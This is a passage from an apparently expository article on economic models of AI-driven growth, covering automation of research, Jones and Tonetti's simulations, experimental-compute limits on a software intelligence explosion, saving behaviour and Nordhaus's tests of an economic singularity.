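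| σ | 10 times the machines | 100 times the machines | Unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do limit research output. A one-off increase in automation raises that limit, but it has no permanent effect on the growth rate if φ is below 1. If σ equals 1, adding machines always raises research output, and by the earlier condition on γ, a large enough automated share can produce a singularity even while people do the remaining tasks.

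With σ above 1, researchers are helpful but not necessary. Aghion and colleagues find that growth then explodes under fairly general conditions, even if machines never take over another task, because the economy can keep building more machines. The explosion also requires φ above 0 if people still make all the goods, but it occurs for any φ if machines can replace people this easily in goods production too. Capital has been accumulating for two centuries without such an explosion, which is a good reason to think that σ is not above 1.

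### Automating research gradually

With σ below 1, growth can still rise permanently if machines keep taking over tasks. Aghion and colleagues assume that they take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year. The fixed number of researchers, S, then has fewer and fewer tasks to cover. Their effective input is C S, where

C = (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ))

The remaining share of tasks, 1 − β, shrinks at the rate θ, so C grows at the rate

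g_C = θ/(1 − σ)

As long as machines are plentiful, the human tasks limit research, and with λ equal to 1 the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ C S A^φ

This is the standard equation with C S as the research input, which grows at the rate g_C + g_S. The balanced growth rate of ideas is therefore

g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

If σ = 0.5, θ = 2%, φ = −2 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, then C grows by 4% a year and ideas grow by (4 + 1)/3, or about 1.7%, a year. Without automation, ideas would grow by 0.33% a year. With the same pace of automation, they grow by 1.3% a year at σ = 0.3 and by 3.7% at σ = 0.8. Growth is exponential in each case, even though machines end up doing almost all of the research.

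These figures depend on machines staying plentiful. In the example, the supply of research machines must grow by more than 5% a year to keep up with C S. Aghion and colleagues assume in this part of the model that people make all the goods, so capital grows only as fast as output, which here is 2.7% a year. Machines would eventually become the scarce input, and idea growth would fall to 0.5%, the same rate as with fully automated research. Their condition holds if φ is positive, but not at φ = −2. The 1.7% figure therefore depends on another source of cheap machines. Computing power has grown much faster than 5% a year, so the parts of research that run on computers may not face this shortage.

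### How much past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure the pace of automation, which Aghion and colleagues had to assume. Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, gives their full method, though they warn that the numbers may still change.

In their model, a firm can use either machines or people for any task and chooses whichever is cheaper. Machines and people each have their own productivity at every task, and both can improve. The growth of total factor productivity (TFP) is then

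TFP growth = h + s d

Here h is the growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources, d is how much faster machines improve than people, and s is capital's share of income. Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing at first, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

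To separate h from d, Jones and Tonetti need to know which tasks machines took over. They assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that remained. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People find walking and seeing easy because these abilities evolved over millions of years, but they did not evolve to play chess. If machines started with tasks that used little labour, automation would have freed fewer workers than Jones and Tonetti assume, and h could be higher.

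To find out how many tasks machines took over, they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each one machines did in different decades. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

TFP in private business grew by 1.2% a year over this period. At the preferred σ of 0.3, h is at most −0.1% a year and d is at least 3.6%. So machines improved much faster than people, and almost all TFP growth came from using them for more tasks. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth would have disappeared.

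This result depends heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If the true automation rate was half as high, the upper bound on h rises to 1.1% and the lower bound on d falls to 0.1%, so improvements in human work and other sources could explain nearly all of the growth. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results.

There is better evidence that σ is below 1. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still, because those estimates include the extra flexibility that firms gain by automating new tasks. The income share of computers also suggests that σ is below 1. It has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, even though computers have become much more powerful and widespread.

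### What infinite software would add

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if software became infinitely productive at the tasks it already does. At σ = 0.5, 1/Y is a sum with one term for each kind of work, and each term's share of the sum equals that work's share of income. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If it became infinitely productive, its term would fall to zero and leave 98% of the sum, so output would be multiplied by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%.

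For other values of σ, making work with an income share s infinitely productive multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all labour (a third of income) | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Work with 95% of income | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The well-known figure of 2% holds for σ = 0.5. At the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use in the March 2026 version, infinite software would add less than 1%. The second row, their rough stand-in for all cognitive work, assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If those workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, output would rise by 48% at σ = 0.3 instead of 19%.

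The calculation shows how little the economy would gain from improving only what software already does. It excludes any effect on research and any new tasks that better software could take over, the two main ways AI is supposed to accelerate growth.

### Simulating the next century

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2. A constant share of output pays for research, so automating production automates research too. New ideas improve machines more than people, which leads firms to automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

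The past can't show whether some tasks will always need people, so the simulations cover three variants. In the first, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the second, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the third, which is the baseline, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

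They run all three with two speeds of progress. One continues the pattern of American private business. The other, which Jones (2026) calls "Moore's Law everywhere" in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| March 2026 version | Continuing the past | Moore's law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
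| Growth at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Loop strength in the baseline | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Infinite income | only if machines take over every task | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If past trends continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth, and the three variants look the same for about 75 years. The acceleration would be hard to detect, because growth rises by only half a percentage point over 50 years, while Jones's 1995 comparison of American growth before 1929 and after 1950 had a margin of error of well over one percentage point. Part of the rise comes from assuming that a 0.6% annual drag on productivity gradually disappears. If Moore's law applied everywhere, however, the acceleration would be obvious by 2030.

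Jones's slides of 1 May 2026 show slightly faster growth in both cases. In the "Moore's law everywhere" case, growth now starts at 4.7% and reaches 13% by 2040. That starting rate is more than twice the historical trend, so the simulated economy has already departed from that trend at the outset. If the departure came later than 2020, the dates would be later too.

### How close the slow case is to exploding

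In the baseline variant, human tasks never disappear, but growth can still explode. Jones and Tonetti show that capital's share of income settles at a constant value s, so in the long run the economy behaves as if σ were 1. The loop strength is

γ = r [0.5 + 4.13 s/(1 − s)]

where r is 1/3. The other two numbers are the percentages by which 1% more ideas improves people and machines when the past continues. With s at about 0.36, they get γ = 0.95. Growth then approaches 19% a year without exploding, but it takes centuries to get close.

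This value is too close to the threshold to settle whether growth explodes. Their formula for s is 1/[μ(1 − σ)], where μ measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate. With their values of μ = 3.46 and σ = 0.3, s is about 0.41, not 0.36. That would raise γ to 1.13, and growth would eventually explode. In Jones and Tonetti's slides of January 2026, which used σ = 0.5, γ was 1.40. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades has held through these revisions, but the data aren't enough to determine whether an explosion follows.

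Jones and Tonetti find it surprising that the explosion takes 40 years with a γ as high as 2.06, and explain the delay by weak links. Their one-variable approximation gives only 23 years, which they call rough because the full model has two variables. The approximation also makes the growth rate rise with income to the power γ − 1, whereas the correct exponent in their model is 1 − 1/γ. Using that exponent and their population growth of 1% a year gives 38 years, close to the simulated 40. Weak links slow the explosion mainly by lowering γ.

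In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth, which has been about 2% a year for 150 years, but he doesn't expect large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The harm from AI could arrive sooner than the benefits, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system long before it made the economy much richer.

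### Whether the past is a guide

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. He was replying to the January version, in which output was 4% above trend by 2040. He lists several features that might change the result but doesn't build a new model. Their effects can be roughly checked in the existing model.

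AI could make research itself more productive, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. This would raise φ. At φ = 0, r triples and γ rises from 0.95 to 2.85, which produces a singularity. But if growth starts at 2% a year, the singularity is still almost 60 years away. Even as φ approaches 1, it stays at least 40 years away, because research spending rises only as fast as output. More productive research alone therefore changes the distant future much more than the next two decades. An earlier singularity would require a jump in growth at the start or a sharp rise in the share of output that goes to research.

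Coey also expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest, while in the model each new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. This is a fair criticism, but companies had the same incentive in the past, so the measured automation rate of 1.7% a year already includes their efforts. To raise that rate, AI would have to make the bottleneck tasks easier to automate, not just more profitable to automate.

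He also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment. The model's machines can already do any task at which they are productive enough, so digital workers matter mainly if they take over many tasks at once. If they take over only cognitive work, the immediate gain is at most 19% according to the table above, or 48% if the displaced workers find equally productive jobs elsewhere.

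His point about joint production may matter more. The model assigns each task to either a machine or a person, but people often work with AI. If AI helped people improve by 5% a year at the tasks machines can't do alone, growth in the variant with permanent human tasks would eventually settle at 5% instead of 0.5%.

### If machines can do every task

In July 2026, the blog Bayesian Investor published a more radical reply to a later version of the model, in which σ = 0.2. The reply predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects robots to be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. The value of σ would then stop mattering, since the remaining weak links would no longer be human.

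In the simulations, 19% of tasks were not yet automated in 2023. To reduce that share to 1% by 2030, as this timetable requires, machines would have to take over 34% of the remaining tasks each year, about 20 times the historical rate. The blogger replies that AI passed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would hardly show the effect. The blogger also points to the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, and expects the trend to carry over to physical work. That extension is the weakest step in the argument, since METR's tasks are mostly software. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models growth when data from one task help to automate others. In one of its cases, these benefits spread only weakly from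 a core of related sectors to the rest of the economy.

If the robots did arrive in 2030 and automate every task, the growth forecast would be reasonable, provided that machines of every kind also improved quickly. Output would follow the AK model, with A rising as machines improved. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of capital wears out each year and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output. If machines everywhere improved by 10% a year, as in the computer industry, growth would start at 13% and reach 30% around 2041. If they improved by only 4% a year, as in private business as a whole, growth would start at 7% and take more than 30 years to reach 30%.

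The blogger is mostly right that σ matters much less once people are no longer needed. Machines may still improve slowly at some tasks, but the economy can build more machines to do them, whereas it can't build more people. Suppose tasks that account for 5% of costs never improve while machines become infinitely good at everything else. At σ = 0.3, moving machines to the tasks that don't improve would still raise output per machine about 70-fold. Such tasks would hold back the economy for long only if they depended on something that investment can't increase, or can increase only slowly. The blogger expects energy to be such a limit.

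## Experimental compute as a limit on automated AI research

Even if AI systems could do everything a human researcher does, the computing power available for experiments might still limit their progress. A researcher who thinks of a new way to train language models usually has to train some models with it to find out whether it works. In the software-only loop, better algorithms let a company run more and more AI researchers on the same hardware, but they may not give those researchers more computing power for their experiments.

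### The ceiling that fixed hardware sets

Let N be research labour, which is all the thinking that people and AI systems do, and let E be experimental compute, the computing power they have for tests. If both carry equal weight, research input is

R = [½ N^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. Researchers who are short of chips can choose their tests more carefully, use smaller models or stop failing runs early. If σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much these measures can help.

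We can choose units so that N and E both start at 1. If E stays at 1 and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research input, just as unlimited machines could at most double output when they did half of the tasks. For any σ below 1, research input can grow by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 32 when σ is about 0.83.

The feedback weakens well before research input reaches the ceiling. As before, the loop accelerates if r e exceeds 1, where e is the percentage gain in research input from a 1% gain in software efficiency. That efficiency gain still provides 1% more labour, but the extra labour adds less and less to research as experiments become scarce. With E at 1,

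e = 1/(1 + N^((1−σ)/σ))

If σ is below 1, this falls towards zero as N grows, so no value of r can keep the loop accelerating forever. The table shows how large r must be for progress to keep speeding up.

| σ | Ceiling on research input | r needed at N = 1 | r needed at N = 10 | r needed at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 2 | 2.6 | 5 |
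| 0.91 | 1,024 | 2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 1 | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Progress can therefore accelerate at first and later slow down. With r = 3, λ = 1 and σ = 0.83, progress speeds up until the AI workforce has grown 32-fold. Software is then improving a third faster than at the start, and its rate of improvement falls from there. Automation might instead raise N a thousandfold almost at once. Research input would then rise about tenfold and software would improve about ten times as fast, but progress would speed up further only if r exceeded 5.

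Equal weights may give labour too much weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the weight of compute at about two thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, with some adjustments. At that weight, the ceiling for σ = 0.83 is about 8 instead of 32. Even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, r has to exceed 3 for the loop to accelerate. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so the loop would slow down.

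### Two opposite estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company will buy much more computing power per employee if it can easily replace thinking with experiments, but won't change the mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

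Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the laboratories' computing power per employee rose even faster. This implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between computing power and labor, so a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing power. If this estimate is right, fixed hardware does not put a ceiling on research progress, and the loop only needs r to exceed 1 to produce a finite-time singularity.

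The second version of the model assumes that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the lab's largest training runs, so it uses research compute divided by the compute of those runs. The runs grew so fast that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. Wages still fell as a share of spending, which suggests that labs couldn't replace these experiments with more work by researchers. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

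The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing power that year as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be badly wrong.

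The estimate of 2.58 is also less robust than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but when they calculate compute prices differently, the first version gives a σ of 0.89, which is below 1 and, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of about 300. They also point out that adding the size of training runs to the regression changed σ, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both helped write, calls their findings inconclusive.

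### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the computation, so it can run twice as many experiments on such models. The number of experiments is then proportional to E A, and labour already grows in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles research input whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling disappears and the condition is again r > 1.

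The counter-argument is that researchers need to know what will work in the next frontier model, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Better algorithms improve the frontier run and the tests in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Learning from tests a thousandth of the size would give a company a thousand times as many useful experiments, but Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed gain doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, the size of a useful test would have to keep shrinking as software improved.

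The truth may lie between these positions. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^k, with k between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input, and the loop keeps accelerating only if r k exceeds 1. At k = 0.5, efficiency has to quadruple for the number of useful experiments to double, so r must exceed 2.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential, because the world can run fewer of them than it could ten years ago. The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck. Josephson (2025) replies in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds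 of advanced chips, probably enough to show which methods will work at scale. Josephson thus concedes part of Davidson's point, since such experiments are far below the frontier. But they have grown in absolute size, and they couldn't keep growing on fixed hardware.

Researchers at Epoch had suggested a σ of 0.7, based on American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to five- or sixfold. Davidson objects that such estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of more workers rather than more capable ones. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than 30-fold. This is an intuition about the maximum speed-up, so it isn't independent evidence for that maximum. He gives a 10–40% chance that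 software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

### Methods whose benefits grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to specific innovations by removing some of them from a small model. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

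Most of the missing progress seems to come from the switch after 2017 from an older model design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The benefit of this switch grows with scale. In tests on models with up to 29 million parameters, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a 77-fold advantage at 2017 computing budgets and, even for an early Transformer, a 352-fold advantage at 2023 budgets. The switch and a better balance between model size and training data together make up 88% of the gains they can account for, measured in logarithms.

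The Transformer's advantage thus kept growing after 2017 because budgets grew. On fixed hardware this source of progress disappears, so historical values of r may be too high for the software-only loop. The growing advantage could also explain why measured progress didn't slow down as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. However, the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope changes the result considerably. The tests also leave out better data and everything discovered after 2023, including recent advances in reinforcement learning.

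Researchers don't always need large experiments to identify methods whose benefits grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage in models thousands of times smaller than today's. But small experiments have also misled researchers. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used them to work out how to divide a growing computing budget between larger models and more data. Their rule allotted too little to data, and at 2023 computing budgets, a company following it would have needed 3.7 times as much computation for the same performance as with the corrected rule. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that researchers tested in 2019 mainly on small models. Memory was seldom a problem in those models, so the technique's value became clear only later.

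Growing budgets may also have led researchers to find methods that work best at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with fixed hardware would instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then understate what a software-only loop could achieve.

### When the hardware keeps growing

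If experimental compute grows, the ceiling on research input rises with it. Suppose σ is 0.83, AI labour is practically unlimited and experimental compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the stock of AI chips. Research input then also grows 3.3-fold a year, and with r = 1.2, software efficiency eventually grows 4.2-fold a year. It would grow just as fast with human researchers if their number also rose 3.3-fold a year. Unlimited AI labour multiplies research input by at most 32. In the long run, this makes efficiency at most 64 times higher than it would otherwise be, but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

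At σ = 1, the AI workforce still raises the growth rate even when the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate growth by itself. With r = 1.2, a weight of two thirds on experiments and the same growth in chips for both uses, efficiency grows about 11-fold a year. If revenue from better AI funds the extra chips, experimental compute also becomes part of the loop and no longer sets an external limit.

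More chips help much less if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful. When a company uses its new chips for larger training runs, each useful experiment also needs more compute, so the number of experiments may not rise at all. To run more of them, the company has to increase experimental compute faster than the size of its largest runs. It can also move chips from running AI researchers to testing their ideas, but that raises the maximum number of experiments only once. OpenAI has recently moved in the other direction. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

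### Experiments on the experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers would now learn more from new experiments than from further analysis of historical data. A laboratory could give researchers computing budgets of random size and measure how much each group discovers. It could also test how well methods found in small runs work in large ones, and estimate how much past progress came from better data. Only a few companies have the hardware to run such experiments at the frontier, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that the results would fully settle the question.

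*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes varying labour as well as compute, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both would be cheaper still, but would probably reveal little about σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour raises research input by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, a difference few managers could detect. AI agents could make it practical to test a hundredfold increase in labour, which would double research input if σ is 0.5 and multiply it by 35 if σ is 2.58.

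An early result, based on a single run, suggests that computing power is not always the first limit. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than that of human contributors. Because the budget covered experiments as well as the agents themselves, the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of computing power.

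Chan, Winter and colleagues still called the evidence on compute mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how far compute limits their progress, and note that better estimates of r need data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Without such data, modelers have to assume a value for σ or leave out experimental compute, as Tadepalli does in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

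## Saving, investment incentives and demand

Chips, robots and factories accumulate only if people give up consumption to pay for them. Aghion and colleagues assume throughout their chapter that the economy invests a constant share of its output. Trammell and Korinek mostly do the same, because saving rates in rich countries have been very roughly constant over the past century. But returns on investment were never very high in that period, and nobody expected to be a hundred times richer within a few decades.

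### How far saving can fall

When machines make all the goods, capital grows at the rate sA − w. If A doubles while the saving rate s halves, sA stays the same and growth doesn't accelerate.

A slower decline in saving may not be enough to prevent an explosion. Suppose that the saving rate falls by ψ% whenever output rises by 1%. With production and research fully automated and λ and η equal to 1, an extra 1% of ideas or of capital then raises investment by only (1 − ψ)%. The loop strength becomes

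γ = (1 − ψ) / [ψ(1 − φ)]

At φ = −2.1, γ exceeds 1 when ψ is below 0.24. At that threshold, the saving rate falls by 16% each time output doubles, from 25% to 21% and then to 18%. It is under 5% once output has risen a thousandfold. Saving can therefore fall a long way without preventing a singularity, as long as it falls gradually.

Saving matters more directly when growth comes only from building more machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, which assumes no new ideas, growth is proportional to the saving rate, so if people save 10% instead of 20%, growth is 15% a year instead of 30%. They think AI could raise or lower saving. Higher returns would encourage it, but people who expect to be rich might consume more now.

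### A household that plans ahead

The standard way to weigh these two effects is to ask how much a household would choose to save. Suppose the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption c rises, in proportion to c^(−θ). (This θ is not the automation rate from the earlier model of gradual automation.) Doubling consumption then cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half if θ = 1 and to a quarter if θ = 2.

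A dollar invested in machines earns A − w a year. If ρ measures the household's impatience, it is content with its plan when the value of an extra dollar falls at the rate A − w − ρ. That value falls θ times as fast as consumption grows, so consumption grows at the rate

g = (A − w − ρ)/θ

With A constant, capital must grow at the same rate as consumption. Setting sA − w equal to g gives the saving rate:

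s = 1/θ + [w − (w + ρ)/θ]/A

The second term approaches zero as A becomes large, so the saving rate approaches 1/θ. The table assumes that 5% of machines wear out each year and that ρ is 2%.

| θ | Saving rate at A = 0.3 | Saving rate at A = 1 | Limit | Growth at A = 0.3 | Growth at A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 98% | 100% | 23% | 93% |
| 2 | 55% | 52% | 50% | 12% | 47% |
| 4 | 36% | 28% | 25% | 6% | 23% |
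| 10 | 24% | 14% | 10% | 2% | 9% |

Households with a high θ save less as machines become more productive, but their saving never falls fast enough to cancel the rise in A.

If A is rising, people also expect higher returns later, so they consume more beforehand. At θ = 2 and A = 0.3, a household saves 55% of its income if it expects A to stay constant, 52% if it expects A to rise by 1% a year, and 30% if it expects A to rise by 10% a year. Lower saving delays accumulation, but the equation for consumption growth still holds at every date, so growth still rises without limit, and the saving rate returns towards 50% as A becomes large.

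Saving stays positive even if people foresee a finite-time singularity. Suppose φ is −2.1, λ is 1 and a fixed share of the machines does research. With T years left, capital grows at the rate 4.1/T, while output and consumption grow at 5.1/T. Capital growth is approximately sA and consumption growth is approximately A/θ, so dividing one by the other gives s = 0.80/θ. The prospect of unlimited wealth reduces long-run saving by only a fifth. The calculation is valid only if θ is above 1, because otherwise a path to infinite consumption has infinite value and the household can't compare such paths.

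These results depend on θ staying constant as people get richer. If every extra thousand dollars of yearly consumption instead reduced the value of the next dollar by a fixed percentage, θ would rise with wealth. At a constant A, consumption would then increase by the same amount each year, so its growth rate would fall toward zero. If A rose by 1% a year, consumption growth would eventually settle at 1% as well, and saving would then fall as fast as A rose.

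### Who receives the income

Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which young people save half of their wages and old people spend everything they own. If robots become 10% more productive in this model, wages eventually fall by about 5%. Investment falls too, so the economy ends up poorer.

Trammell and Korinek, however, cite Berg and colleagues' observation that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital income. Automation could therefore raise the overall saving rate by shifting income toward capital, even if each group kept saving the same share of its income. For example, if workers saved 10% of their income and owners of capital saved 40%, the economy would save 20% when capital received a third of income, and almost 40% when capital received nearly all of it.

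### Three ways demand might run out

People can have enough of one good and still want more of others. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) tested how such shifts in spending affect American growth by comparing price changes with spending changes in 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. The share of spending tended to fall slightly where prices fell fastest, which is the pattern behind Baumol's cost disease.

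Such satiation in particular goods does not stop accumulation, because investors can build machines to make something else. It lowers GDP growth only if spending moves to goods that improve slowly. If half of spending goes to goods whose output grows by 10% a year and half to goods whose output grows by 1%, total growth is 5.5%. If the fast-growing half shrinks to a tenth of spending, growth falls to 1.9%. In Nordhaus's data, these shifts have lowered annual growth by only about 0.1 percentage points.

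Six groups of information goods and services, including telephones and internet access, gained a larger share of spending as their prices fell. But Nordhaus found no consistent sign among them that demand was responsive enough to price to explain the gain. Even very responsive demand couldn't produce a singularity by itself, because total consumption can't permanently grow faster than its fastest-growing part.

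A more radical possibility is that people will have enough of everything. John Maynard Keynes expected in 1930 that his grandchildren's main problem would be how to use their leisure. Almost a century later, Nordhaus sees no sign that people have had enough goods or leisure. If they did, households would have no reason to save for higher consumption, and capital accumulation would stop unless somebody wanted machines for another purpose, such as research or military power. This could happen too late to prevent very fast growth. If people were satisfied at 100 times today's consumption, an economy could grow by 30% a year for more than 17 years before reaching that level.

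People might also permanently prefer some goods because a person made them. Investment can't increase the number of people, so this preference can hold back growth even if machines are equally good at the work. The effect depends on whether machine-made goods can compensate for a shortage of human-made ones. Trammell and Korinek consider industrial and handmade goods close substitutes, since people spent a larger share of their income on industrial goods as these became plentiful. If that pattern continues, human-made goods will make up a shrinking share of spending.

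Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution between machine-made and human-made goods is 0.5, that the two start with equal shares, and that the supply of human-made goods is fixed. Unlimited machine-made goods could then at most double consumption, measured by weighting each good by its current value. Measured growth would fade because almost all spending would go to things that only people could supply. Accumulation would continue, however, and households would eventually invest half of what the machines produced, because the value of extra machine-made goods would fall roughly as if θ were 2.

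Erdil and Besiroglu think people who raise this objection may not be taking seriously the possibility of an AI that can flexibly replace people. Their reply works against doubts about the quality of AI's work, but is less convincing when someone wants to hear a human singer and would not accept a perfect imitation.

### What GDP would record

In the example with human-made goods, growth in measured output also depends on the prices that statisticians use. If output of machine-made goods increases 100-fold and output of human-made goods stays the same, total output rises about 50-fold at the original prices. It rises by only 1% at the final prices, because human-made goods are then extremely expensive. Updating the prices continuously, as statisticians now try to do, gives a twofold increase. All three figures describe the same change in physical output, so a forecast of explosive GDP growth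 also involves a forecast of what people will still find scarce.

New goods are harder to measure because they have no earlier price. Suppose a household spends $100 a week and moves $10 of that from other purchases to a new medicine. If statisticians add the medicine to their price index only after its launch, measured consumption doesn't change at that moment, even if the household would have given up half of its other consumption to get the medicine. If an economy invented many such goods, its GDP could greatly understate how well off people were.

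Erdil and Besiroglu define their 30% threshold by measured output. They require statistics that are at least as good as those of today's richest economies, include new products and sample often enough. In an economy that changed completely every few months, statisticians would have to work much faster to meet that standard.

### Nordhaus's supply-side tests

Nordhaus's other tests concern production. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year and asks what an economy approaching it should look like. In his model, information capital, such as computers and software, improves at a constant rate and can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, this capital accounts for more and more of production, and growth rises without limit. Because technology improves at a constant rate, this is a Type I explosion. In a simulation with 10% improvement a year and an elasticity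 of 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to become extreme. Wages also grow explosively, even though workers receive a shrinking share of income.

| What the model predicts | Result for the United States | Data | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour have an elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous: the estimate can't be distinguished from 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | – |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 | 1890–2014 | – |
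| Capital's share of income rises | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | 1948–2015 | About 100 years |
| The ratio of capital to output rises ever faster | Negative: it fell slowly | From 1960 | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, although the share of computers has recently fallen | 1960–2012 | Over 100 years |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology | Negative | To 2014 | – |

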